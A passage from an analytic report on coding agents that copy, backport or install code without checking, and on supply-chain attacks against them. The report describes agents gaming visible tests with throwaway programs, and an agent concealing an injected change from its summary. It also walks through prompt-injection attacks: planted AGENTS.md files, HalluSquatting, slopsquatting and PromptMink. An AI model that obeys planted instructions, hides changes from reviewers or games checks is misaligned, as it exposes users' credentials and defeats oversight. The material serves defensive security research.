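Sun and colleagues then asked the agents to review the vulnerable code for bugs, and the agents identified the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain their choice, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. An agent's account of its reasons may be inaccurate, but the comparison between repository versions independently shows that the existing code influenced the result.

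The agents therefore often knew enough to reject the code but did not use that knowledge while writing. However, agents can still miss problems when asked to review code. Goel and colleagues asked agents to audit their own patches for unnecessary code, and the agents found only 35.5% of it.

Sun and colleagues studied code that was already in the repository, not code an agent had fetched, and they excluded deliberate attacks. The imitation they found could extend to retrieved snippets, but they did not test this.

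### Why agents might skip the check

One explanation is that training rewards a finished patch and gives little credit for checking whether the patch is right or even needed. Gloaguen and colleagues favour this explanation, noting that training tasks mostly require a change, but it remains a conjecture because they did not compare models trained under different rewards. Consistent with it, raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased correct abstention only from 61.5% to 65.8%, which is within the margin of error.

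*Building to the Test* (2026) also found that agents worked towards whatever check they could see. The agents were asked to build a software library. When they had access to the tests, they passed them with a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. They built too little of the library when they had no access. This shows that a visible check affects what agents deliver, but not that training is the cause.

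A simple bias towards action also cannot explain why Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini left a wrong patch unchanged in most cases, since a reward for producing patches should have led them to edit there too. Difficulty telling working code from broken code would explain both kinds of error, and it may matter as much as a bias towards action.

Agents may also treat upstream code as authoritative, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. Sun and colleagues show that existing code influences what agents write, and the experiment with wrong patches is consistent with deference to earlier work. But neither study gave agents the same patch under different labels, for example as a merged upstream change and as an anonymous forum post. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether agents defer to the source or simply imitate whatever code is in the context.

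The effect of prompts has the strongest support. The FixedBench experiments show that wording changes how often agents act on a check, at least for out-of-date bug reports. The usual explanation, that nobody asked for a check, is incomplete, because in these experiments asking for one did not help until the prompt allowed the agent to stop. In Sun and colleagues' tasks, security warnings reduced the copying of vulnerabilities but did not end it, and an instruction to follow the existing code style increased it. None of these studies included a prompt telling the agent to test a retrieved patch and discard it if the test failed.

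Checking also takes time, and some environments make it impossible. Liu and Han had to drop eight tasks because the tests call a public web service and hang without a network, so an agent working offline could not have run the full tests for those tasks either. In the harder setting of FixedBench, correct abstention fell by 15 points for Sonnet and 8 points for GPT-5.4 mini. This suggests obstacles to checking matter, but Gloaguen and colleagues removed the git history and the working environment together, so the drop may partly reflect the loss of the commit that contained the fix. With permission to abstain, both models recovered most of the loss and exceeded their default rates in the easier setting, so in many cases the agent could have checked but had not.

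Agents also sometimes run tests more often than they need to. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had one test still failing on a Django task. It ran one set of tests 22 times and another 18 times without changing its patch again, ran out of steps, and failed the task.

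## When does a genuine upstream fix break the code it is applied to?

A correct upstream fix can break the code it is applied to if the fix relies on something that is missing or different there, such as an earlier change or the way a function behaves. No attacker is needed, and the patch may apply without warning. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with fixes that agents fetch, but studies of related tasks show how such failures arise, and that agents often make mistakes when a fix needs to be adapted.

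### Upgrading, backporting and adapting

When a project upgrades to a release that contains the fix, the fix runs in the code the upstream maintainers wrote it for. But the release also includes every other change since the old version, and the project's own code may rely on behaviour that has changed.

Backporting means applying only the fix to an older version of a project. The fix then runs alongside older functions that its developers may not have considered.

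Adapting a snippet from another project is usually riskier because the two projects share no history. Git cannot list what changed between them, so the agent has to work out what the snippet assumes about each function, setting and data format it uses.

Chainguard, which sells patched software packages, says in *This Shit is Hard* that upgrading is the easy job and backporting the harder one. It argues that a patch that is correct on the latest release should not be trusted on an older one until someone proves it correct there. The two jobs also call for different tests, because the main risk after an upgrade is in the project's own code that calls the package, while the main risk after a backport is in the patched code itself.

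### What a clean apply shows

A patch consists of one or more hunks, each of which lists the lines to remove, the lines to add, a few unchanged lines on either side, and an approximate line number. To apply a hunk, git looks for a place in the named file where the unchanged lines and the lines to remove all match, then makes the replacement. It doesn't read any other file or look up the functions that the new lines call, so a clean apply shows only that the unchanged and removed lines matched.

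A patch can apply without error and still be wrong. In *LLVM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in the LLVM compiler project, 35.77% of the models' incorrect patches still applied. The models wrote those patches themselves, so the figure does not measure how often an upstream fix fails when applied to different code.

An agent that downloads a corrected file and overwrites the local copy skips even this comparison.

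### A timeout in the wrong unit

An invented example shows how a sound fix can go wrong without any visible conflict. Suppose a program asks a server for its status, and hangs forever if the server never replies. The program uses a function called `fetch`, defined in a separate file, which accepts an optional timeout. In the old release, the timeout is in seconds. Upstream later changed the unit to milliseconds, and some time after that it fixed the hang with this patch:

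```
 def check_status(url):
-    reply = fetch(url)
+    reply = fetch(url, timeout=500)
     return reply.status
```

On upstream's main branch, the patch sets a timeout of 500 milliseconds, so the program now gives up after half a second. The old branch measures timeouts in seconds. The patch still applies there without conflict because the original call passed no timeout, so its three lines did not need editing when the unit changed. On the old branch, the program hangs for 500 seconds, which is more than eight minutes.

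| Check on the old branch | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the patch | Passes | The surrounding lines match |
| Run the compiler or type checker | Passes | 500 is a valid number in either unit |
| Compare the change with the upstream commit | Passes | The two are identical |
| Run existing tests with a server that replies | Passes | The timeout never runs out |
| Test that a stand-in for `fetch` receives 500 | Passes | The real `fetch` never runs |
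| Test that a silent server causes an error within two seconds | Fails | The real `fetch` waits 500 seconds |

A reviewer who reads only the diff would probably miss the mistake too, because the diff doesn't state the unit. The last test catches it because it runs the real function, recreates the original failure and measures the time. A test that only waited for an error would still pass, even though the error would arrive eight minutes late.

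The agent could also catch the error by opening the definition of `fetch` on the old branch. The correct backport is `timeout=0.5` if the old function accepts fractions. Backporting the earlier change of unit would be risky because a call that exists only on the old branch and passes 30 to mean 30 seconds would then time out after 30 milliseconds.

### Other ways a sound fix fails

A fix can break the code it is applied to when it relies on an earlier commit that the code lacks. In 2023, Linux maintainers backported a fix for the ext4 file system to several stable kernels, which are older versions that mainly receive fixes. Kara (2023), a kernel developer at SUSE, warned that the fix was corrupting data on stable kernels older than 6.5.

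The new ext4 code returned a non-zero value after certain writes. Linux 6.5 had changed iomap, a shared layer of the kernel, so that only negative values stopped it from updating the file position. Older kernels lacked that change, so any non-zero value stopped the update. Direct writes then ended up in the wrong locations, as an analysis quoted in *Re: ext4 data corruption in 6.1 stable tree* (Machek, 2023) explains.

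The fix caused no data corruption on the main branch, which already had the iomap change, as dharding (2023) noted in a reader comment. LWN's *Ext4 data corruption in stable kernels* reports that the problem delayed the release of Debian 12.3 images. People made this backport, so it is evidence of what a missing commit can do rather than of how agents behave. The missing change was outside ext4, so searching only the history of the ext4 files would not have found it. Another LWN commenter says that any earlier kernel commit could be such a dependency.

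A function or default may also have changed between the two versions. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that carry security fixes between versions of C and C++ projects. In Fast-DDS, a messaging library, some generated patches called `logError` although the target version used `EPROSIMA_LOG_ERROR`. A compiler can usually detect a missing name like this, but not the timeout error, where the name is the same and only the behaviour differs.

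An agent may apply only part of a fix that spans several files. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a Linux change added a field to a structure that carries arguments between functions. The target, the kernel of the mobile operating system GrapheneOS, had no such structure, so the new value had to pass through a chain of four functions. PortGPT, a backporting agent, made two changes in header files, getting one value wrong, and omitted all eight changes to the implementation code.

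A backport can correctly leave out a file that the original fix changed, because the older version may not need that part of the change. *BackportBench* (Zhong, Huang and He, 2025) examined 619 backports that projects had released for Python, Java and JavaScript packages. The backport changed the same non-test files as the original in 91.9% of cases and left out at least one in 5.2%. Comparing the files changed by the backport with those changed by the original could therefore reveal a partial copy, but it would also flag some correct backports.

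Local modifications can conflict with a fix in two ways. If the project has edited the same lines, git reports a conflict, and an agent that resolves it by taking upstream's version throughout may delete a local change that mattered, such as an extra permission check. If the local change is elsewhere, git reports nothing, even when the two changes are incompatible. Chainguard describes this happening between security patches, where applying one may expose a way around another or bring back a vulnerability that an earlier patch had closed.

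The published fix may be incomplete. When Zhong and colleagues paired commits that addressed the same vulnerability, some pairs were successive patches to the same version rather than backports. An agent that copies only the first patch misses the later ones. The tests published with that patch may still pass, because its authors might have overlooked the same case in the patch and the tests.

In a small test published by the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine Kubernetes bugs. On one of them, agents in two of the three setups found part of a fix already in the code and stopped early, missing a second required change. This is a single bug, and the agents had not fetched the partial fix themselves, but it fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents often leave a wrong patch in place.

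### How often automated tools get a backport right

Yang and colleagues compared four backporting tools on 634 security fixes from 2024 or later. PortGPT is an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Mystique and PPatHF prompt smaller language models fine-tuned for the task, and TSBPort uses program analysis without a language model. A backport counted as successful only if every changed function and file either matched the project's own backport or closely resembled it and passed a manual check.

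| Change needed to the original patch | Cases | PortGPT | TSBPort | Mystique | PPatHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 85.2% | 35.8% | 32.7% | 29.0% |
| New location only | 297 | 74.4% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 15.2% |
| Changes of syntax, such as new names | 79 | 49.4% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| Changes of logic or structure | 96 | 24.0% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

This scoring may reject a correct backport that takes a different approach, so Yang and colleagues also ran the backported code for 45 fixes, each with a working attack on the vulnerability and a developer test. PortGPT's backports blocked the attack and passed the test in 36 cases, compared with 17 for SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent also running GPT-4o. Feedback from failed builds and tests raised PortGPT's total only to 37.

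GPT-4o is old by 2026 standards, so these results probably understate what current agents can do. The sharp drop on fixes that need structural changes may be a more lasting result than the absolute rates.

To see why the tools failed, Yang and colleagues examined 120 failed attempts at the two harder kinds of backport. In 45.0% of them, the patch was malformed, was in the wrong place, lacked a required edit or included unrelated ones. In 39.2%, the tool made only some of the changes that had to go together. In 8.3%, the patch used a function or type that the target lacked. In another 6.7%, the code compiled but behaved wrongly because something differed between the versions. The timeout error is this last kind of failure, which was uncommon in the sample but is the hardest to notice.

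Success rates also depend on how a tool is tested. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how developers find and repair bugs in operating-system kernels, calls backporting the one kernel repair task with robust automation. It cites FixMorph, a tool that correctly backported 75% of 350 patches. Yang and colleagues measured a 28.1% success rate for the same tool, using a different sample and their own scoring.

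*BackportBench* avoids some of these scoring problems by running tests on each of its 202 tasks. Zhong and colleagues report that an agent did better than older patch-porting methods, especially when the fix needed changes to logic or structure, though results varied by programming language. Neither benchmark tracks patches in production, so neither can show whether an agent's faulty backport has harmed users.

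### Hidden breakage in package upgrades

*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for upgrades through DEPBENCH, a benchmark built from 203 real dependency upgrades. Luo, He and colleagues selected merged pull requests in which a bot had proposed a newer package version and a person had also needed to change the project's code.

They divided each pull request into three patches. One updates the version numbers (m), one contains the developer's repair (c), and one changes the tests (t). Starting from the project before the upgrade (b), they then required four results:

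| State of the project | Required result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| b | Pass | The project worked before the upgrade |
| b + m + t | Fail | The upgrade needs a repair |
| b + m + c + t | Pass | The developer's repair is sufficient |
| b + c + t | Fail | The repair and tests depend on the upgrade |

The fourth condition excludes pull requests in which the repair fixed an unrelated bug. Each agent received the old project and an instruction to upgrade the package, but not the developer's repair or the changed tests. The agent could download the new version of the package and read its documentation, but the benchmark blocked access to the project's own repository and pull requests.

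The best combination of agent and model solved about half of the tasks. In the first version of the paper, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 did best, solving 104 of 203 (51.2%). In a revised version, Codex solved 99 and GitHub's Copilot CLI, running the same model, solved 100 (49.3%). The benchmark includes only upgrades that needed a repair, so these results don't mean that half of all upgrades go wrong.

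The most common problem was an incomplete migration, which the revised analysis found in 36.5% of failures. In one task, a new version of a GitLab library changed IDs from `int` to the larger `int64`. Copilot CLI recognised the change but updated only part of the code. One function still returned the old type, and a hidden test failed.

Wrong output appeared in 31.5% of failures. In one case, the database ArcadeDB upgraded its query engine, which now raises an error when a sum exceeds the largest 64-bit integer. Codex and Copilot CLI, both running GPT-5.5, each added or modified code to preserve the old behaviour, so the hidden test failed.

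The project's visible test for this case still checked for the old behaviour, so a correct upgrade would have failed it. An agent that kept working until the visible tests passed would have made the wrong repair. This problem may be common in the benchmark. According to the paper's first version, the hidden tests in 142 of the 203 tasks changed existing expectations or test data to suit the new package.

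It is less certain how often failed upgrades passed the visible tests. A post also titled *Update from Hell* on Daniel Vaughan's blog reports that the first version of the paper found that 61.8% of the failed runs it analysed had passed every visible test. This figure may be unreliable, because the revised paper omits it and other counts in the post differ from the paper's.

Luo, He and colleagues also gave agents written guidance to follow during upgrades, which was to read the migration notes for the exact version, search for every use of the old interface and run focused checks after the last edit. With it, Copilot CLI's total rose from 100 to 115 and Codex's from 99 to 105. Codex's gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

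### When copying unchanged is safer

Maintainers reviewed the upstream fix as published, so any edit an agent makes is code they have not seen. This is a good argument for copying a fix unchanged where possible. Chainguard similarly backports only patches that upstream maintainers have already merged.

Of the 634 fixes Yang and colleagues studied, 459 (72%) needed no change or only a new location. PortGPT, which uses a model to adapt each patch, failed on about 100 of these and succeeded on 66% of cases overall. A tool that put every patch in the right place without editing it would have scored higher.

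However, that comparison favours copying, because the scoring treats the project's own backport as the right answer, and in those 459 cases the project had kept the fix's code unchanged. A tool also doesn't know in advance which fixes need editing. In the other 175 cases, an unchanged copy would not have matched the project's backport. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of those 175 patches would have applied cleanly, which would make the failure easy to miss.

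Writing a new fix can be much harder than transferring one. *SoK* reports that language models repaired at most 6% of 80 hard kernel crashes when they had to write the fix themselves. The survey attributes the better results in backporting to the original patch, which already contains the correct fix. The crashes were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the gap between 6% and FixMorph's 75% overstates the advantage of transferring a fix.

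Copying an upstream fix unchanged is safer when the target matches the maintainers' code in everything the fix relies on, as it does on a benchmark of old bugs. On an older branch or a modified copy, the agent has to confirm that the functions and defaults the fix uses behave the same way and that any earlier commits it needs are present. It also has to check for local changes that interfere with the fix and for later corrections to it.

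If one of these conditions fails, a small edit to the fix keeps more of the reviewed code than a rewrite would. In the timeout example, the agent needs to change only one number. Even if the agent copies the fix unchanged, it needs to test for the original failure in the target code, because the maintainers reviewed and tested the fix on a different version of the program.

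## How can attackers exploit agents that install or copy without checking?

An attacker can exploit such an agent by placing a malicious package, repository or instruction file where the agent will take it for a normal part of its task. A test for the original failure will often reveal a well-meant but faulty backport, but malicious code can pass that test and do its advertised job while also stealing credentials. In tests, researchers have got many agents to run planted code, and they have seen agents install unknown packages inside real companies. There is much less public evidence that anyone has lost money or data because of an agent.

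### Why an unchecked install is worse than an unchecked snippet

A package's install script runs during installation, with the permissions of whoever started the install. On a developer's machine, these usually include access to source code, saved passwords and access keys. A copied snippet is less immediate a risk because it doesn't run until somebody runs the program that contains it, and a reviewer can read all of it in the diff first. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, a guide from the security company Aikido, Durnas says a typical install script collects any credentials it finds, such as cloud service keys and npm tokens, and sends them to the attacker. Uninstalling the package doesn't undo the theft, and a stolen publishing token may let the attacker add malicious code to the victim's own packages.

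The diff for a new dependency may be a single line with a name and a version number, so a reviewer sees neither its code nor the further packages it brings in. npm also accepts a web address as a dependency. Durnas notes that some attackers use this to keep harmful code out of the published package, where a simple scanner would look.

Because of that single line, every colleague who works on the project will also install the package, as will the servers that build and test the project. If the package's code alters what those servers produce, it can also reach the project's users. Unlike a copied snippet, a package can turn malicious in a later release, sometimes because an attacker has stolen publishing access, as in the compromise of the Cline package in February 2026.

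A registry can remove a malicious package to protect everyone who has not yet installed it, but nobody can recall a malicious snippet from the projects that already contain it. An attacker could also publish example code that omits a safeguard, hoping agents will imitate it. Sun and colleagues' results make this plausible, though their experiments involved no attacker and no retrieved code.

### Slopsquatting

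A language model predicts a package name in the same way as any other text, so it sometimes produces a plausible name that belongs to no package. Installing that name normally fails with a harmless error. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent, so that the install succeeds and delivers the attacker's code. The attacker need not contact the victim or tamper with the model. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews a first upload.

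Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented the attack in 2023, but it wasn't named "slopsquatting" until April 2025. Accounts differ on who coined the name. According to Nesbitt, who posted it on Mastodon, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested it after Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name. Nesbitt said the suggestion came during a conversation about registries' logs of failed requests, which show what missing packages people try to install.

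The best-known measurement of how often models recommend packages that don't exist is a study by Spracklen and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. It covered 576,000 code samples from 16 models. According to Nesbitt's summary, 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist, and the rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repeats. The attack is practical because this repetition lets an attacker predict what a stranger's model will suggest.

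Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Churilov put the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. A package name counted as invented if no such package existed when the model produced it. Churilov checked this against the live registries in two rounds, using two methods. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names in the answers were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. Unlike the earlier open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in this test, did no worse than the others. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make these rates too low.

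The five models had 104 invented package names in common. These are fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in the study, but they account for 2,699 (42%) of the 6,363 times a model mentioned an invented name. An attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of several companies' models. Some of these names are unavailable, however. Four of the npm names are in a namespace that only one organisation can use, and PyPI's staff told Churilov that the registry's rules already blocked many of the Python names on an earlier version of the list.

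Churilov's models answered from memory, but a coding agent can look up a package name before installing it. The lookup prevents accidental failures by showing when nobody has registered a name, but it does little against an attacker who has already registered it. To reject the attacker's package, the agent would have to check more than whether it exists, such as who published it and when. Error messages can also mislead an agent. A Python module doesn't always share its package's name, so an agent that reads about a missing module may try to install a package with the module's name and get whatever somebody has registered under that name.

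An invented package name is dangerous only if an attacker registers it. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. Some of these registrations may be harmless, because researchers also reserve names to keep attackers from using them, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the packages. But one of the 25 contained malware, which npm then removed. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the tests, though the registries had since taken those packages down.

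Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake for about six months. The exposure had no visible effect. Somebody registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. This comparison could have detected only a large increase in registrations.

A malicious package with a plausible name isn't proof of slopsquatting. Durnas gives the example of `unused-imports`, a malicious npm package that a model might suggest instead of the genuine `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. It was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February. Durnas concedes that Aikido cannot prove what the attacker intended, and some of the downloads may have come from old documentation or projects that already listed the package.

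### Invented names that reached real projects

In early 2024, Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. The tool is real, but its package has a different name. Lanyado published an empty package under the invented name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into the documentation of one of its public repositories. Coding agents were not yet common, so most of the downloads probably came from people following such documentation.

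The `react-codeshift` case involved agents more directly. The name combines those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. It first appeared in one commit of 47 skills generated by a language model, and apparently nobody checked whether the package existed. According to Durnas, the name had spread to 237 repositories by January 2026, mostly through copies of the original, and somebody had translated the skills into Japanese. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, then registered the name before an attacker could.

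The package continued to receive a couple of downloads a day. Durnas attributes them to agents that followed the skills and called `npx`, a command that downloads a package and runs it in one step. This inference is reasonable because the name had no other known use, but a download count does not show who downloaded the package, and automated scanners also download new packages.

An experiment inside companies provides better evidence on that point. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that researchers collected 8,265 files that websites publish to guide language models, usually named `llms.txt`. Of these, 120 pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them.

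Within an hour, the server received a message from a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed, from other large companies and from startups. Each message listed the programs that had led to the install, which included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. So the agents had installed the packages, and the packages had run. The packages were harmless only because the researchers had published them before an attacker could.

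An attacker can exploit an unregistered name in such a file whether a model invented it or the site's owner never published the package. The agent also had some reason to trust the name, because it came from the site's own documentation. The few dozen responses do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the files and declined to install anything.

### PromptMink

In a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink, attackers published packages under names they chose, instead of waiting for a model to invent a name as in slopsquatting. They wrote documentation that would make an agent pick these packages. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) traces more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months and attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

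The packages came in two layers. A bait package offered useful functions for cryptocurrency software and contained no harmful code. It listed many popular packages as dependencies, along with a malicious one that stole files. When npm removed the malicious package, the attackers could publish a replacement and make the bait depend on it, so the bait kept whatever reputation it had built.

Press accounts differ on the packages and dates, but Pezo's report allows a fairly clear sequence:

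| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The attackers publish `@hash-validator/v2`, which steals files, and soon afterwards the bait `@solana-launchpad/sdk` |
| 7 October 2025 | npm removes `@hash-validator/v2`, and the attackers release the same code as `@validate-sdk/v2` that day |
| January 2026 | A bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, writes that it used the bait package |
| 28 February 2026 | A commit that lists Claude Opus as co-author adds the malicious dependency to `openpaw-graveyard`, an automated trading agent |
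| March 2026 | New versions of `@validate-sdk/v2` also copy whole projects |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* describes the February commit as adding `@validate-sdk/v2`. Pezo's introduction does too, but his detailed account says that the trading agent added `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, which included `@validate-sdk/v2` as a dependency. A reviewer who checked only the package named in the project's own dependency list would therefore have found no malicious code. Panther, another security company, dates the first PromptMink packages to February 2026. Pezo's earlier date is better supported because it rests on a chain of releases that passed on identical code.

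Pezo thinks coding agents may have been the real targets, because the documentation contains long boasts about how well each package does its job. An attacker can also test such documentation on the same models that the victims use and revise it until the models recommend the package, which is much harder to do with human victims. But persuasive documentation appeals to people too, and Pezo's two examples of agents being fooled, the Moltbook bot and the February commit, are too few to show that agents were easier to fool than people.

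The co-author line is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is ordinary text that anyone can write in a commit. Panther reports that operators of a related campaign forged commit authorship to make their repositories look trustworthy. Even if the line is accurate, it doesn't show whether Claude chose the package or a developer asked for it.

Pezo writes that the malware gave the attackers access to users' wallets and funds through leaked credentials. This is a serious compromise, but access alone does not show that the attackers stole any funds.

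### Invented repositories and skills

Models also guess at identifiers other than package names. A GitHub address contains both the owner's name and the project's, but users tend to remember only the project's. An agent asked to "clone librepods" has to work out who owns the repository. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, found that models produced a wrong owner for 92% of recently popular repositories, and that anyone could register some of the wrong addresses. They call the resulting attack HalluSquatting.

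An attacker can put instructions addressed to the agent in a repository that contains no malware. The agent reads them after fetching the repository, and if it follows them, it runs the attacker's commands with the permissions the user has given it. This is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an agent should treat only as information.

Spira and colleagues tested the whole attack on real products. It succeeds if the agent fetches the attacker's copy and then runs the planted commands. Cursor's agent fetched the copy in 7 of 20 trials and ran the commands in 5 of those 7, so the attack succeeded in 25% of trials. The table shows the trials of attacks meant to run code on the user's machine.

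| Agent | Model | Request | Fetched the attacker's copy | Ran the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Sonnet 4.5 | Clone a repository | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | Clone a repository | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | Clone a repository | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | Clone a repository | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | Clone a repository | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
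| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Clone a repository | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | Install a skill | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenClaw | Sonnet 4.6 | Install a skill | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| OpenClaw | Opus 4.6 | Install a skill | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ZeroClaw | Sonnet 4.6 | Install a skill | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NanoClaw | Sonnet 4.6 | Install a skill | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

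Cursor CLI usually fetched the wrong repository but seldom ran the planted commands, while Copilot Chat fetched it less often but ran the commands every time. The higher rates for skills make sense because a skill consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow, so a malicious one does not stand out.

Each combination had only 10 or 20 trials, so the ranking of the tools means little. The 95% interval is 43% to 82% for Windsurf and 8% to 42% for Gemini CLI. The trials on coding assistants also centred on one project, librepods, whose owner is hard to guess from its name. Several of the models are now old. Spira and colleagues ran the attacks themselves and informed the vendors before publishing, so the results show what is possible but don't measure how often criminals do it.

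### Planted instruction files

Many coding agents read a file of project instructions when they start, such as `AGENTS.md` for Codex or `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. Developers use these files to explain how to build and test a project, so the agents treat them as trusted.

In October 2026, the security company Forever reported that its software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing `function-color`, a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. Nobody knew how the file had got there. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), a website probably saved it, since websites can save files to that folder without the user's approval. Operating systems warn users before opening a downloaded program,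 but not before opening a text file.

Forever's researchers then gave the same file to Codex on a test machine. As Help Net Security explains, Codex ignores such a file in a folder it does not trust, but it treats Downloads as trusted once the user has worked there. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex installed and ran the package the file named, whatever task the user had set. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in, and the researchers ran the real malware once. Codex also changed its own settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in unrelated projects would run the attacker's command too.

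The file was a long, dull set of engineering guidelines, and this form seems to have mattered, since Codex refused a short request to install the package. Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a separate file asking it to send its traffic through an attacker's server, and it complied in about 50% of tests. The server could then capture the user's login token.

The number of people exposed depends on where they start their agents. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever's customers run an agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. Forever sells protection against this risk, so it has an interest in the findings, and its customers may not be typical. The success rates apply only to agents already opened in that folder.

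A malicious package can also write the agent's instruction file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security team built a harmful Go library. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex, it created an `AGENTS.md` with instructions to insert a five-minute delay into the user's program and leave the change out of the agent's summary. The agent's lack of internet access did not prevent the attack, because the setup step had already downloaded the library.

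### Code that arrives after the review

If a skill tells an agent to download something each time it runs, a person reviewing the skill sees only the download's name or address. Whoever controls that name or address can later change what it delivers without changing the reviewed files. The skills that mention `react-codeshift` work this way. The instruction failed while nobody owned the name, but after Eriksen registered it, agents that followed the instruction ran Eriksen's package. If an attacker had registered the name instead, they would have run the attacker's package.

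Attackers can also hide malicious code outside the repository that an agent installs. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) reports a demonstration by 0DIN, a security research group at Mozilla, that used a repository with ordinary setup instructions and no malicious code. Its Python package failed on first use and printed a command that would supposedly fix the problem. An agent such as Claude Code ran the command, which fetched text from a server that the researchers controlled and executed it. Because the harmful code was on the server, neither a reviewer nor a scanner could have found it in the repository.

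The demonstration used an agent of the kind developers use, but it assumes that a developer has already opened a stranger's repository and asked the agent to set it up, which is a common request. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Vaughan (2026) writes that every agent starts work in a new repository by reading the setup instructions and running the install command. He discusses a July 2026 paper by Bagmar and Saraf on attacks that alter only those instructions. To detect such an attack, an agent would have to find out what the command downloads, because reading its wording carefully is not enough. 0DIN recommends that agents also show the user what the command downloads.

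Published packages can also differ from the source code that people review. `codexui-android`, a web interface for Codex, worked as advertised for about a month after its release. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* reports that an update on npm then began stealing users' login tokens, while the code on GitHub stayed clean. An agent that read the GitHub repository before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

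### How much the agent adds

The table sorts these cases by how far the attack got. Only the last two involve malicious code that ran outside a test.

| Case | How far it got | The agent's part |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSquatting | Demonstration | Large: the agent guessed the address and followed the planted text |
| Forever's file for Claude Code | Demonstration | Large: the file is inert unless an agent reads it |
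| 0DIN's repository | Demonstration | Moderate: the error message could mislead a person too |
| NVIDIA's Go library | Demonstration | Moderate: the library was already running, and the agent hid the change |
| `function-color` | Attempted install, which Forever blocked | Large: the order came from a file written for agents |
| `react-codeshift` | Installs of a harmless package | Probably large, but inferred from downloads |
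| Names in `llms.txt` files | Installs of harmless packages inside companies | Large: records of the installs name the agents |
| PromptMink | Malicious dependency in a project, with access to wallets | Uncertain: the evidence is a co-author line |
| `codexui-android` | Theft of login tokens | None known: developers chose and ran the tool |

The evidence that an agent's involvement mattered is strongest where the package was harmless or something blocked the install. In the case with the clearest theft, people installed the tool themselves. This may be partly because researchers who plant a package can record which program installed it, while the victim of a real theft may never find out whether an agent or a colleague added the dependency.

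Almost all of these methods are older than coding agents. Nesbitt recalls that in 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan ran code inside more than 35 large companies, including Apple and Microsoft, by publishing packages with the same names as their internal ones. The attack worked because some package managers preferred the public version, and it involved no language model. Nesbitt suggests that models could make this attack easier by recommending internal names that leaked into their training data, so attackers would not have to discover them one by one. Nesbitt calls the idea speculative and knows of no case.

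OpenAI accepted NVIDIA's report of its test but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. NVIDIA agrees that the attacker must already be able to run code, but it sees a new danger in an agent that conceals changes from its reviewers. OpenAI's reasoning fits NVIDIA's test well, because a malicious library could do most of the damage on its own. It does not apply to `function-color`, where the attacker had only a text file on the machine and needed the agent to fetch the malware.

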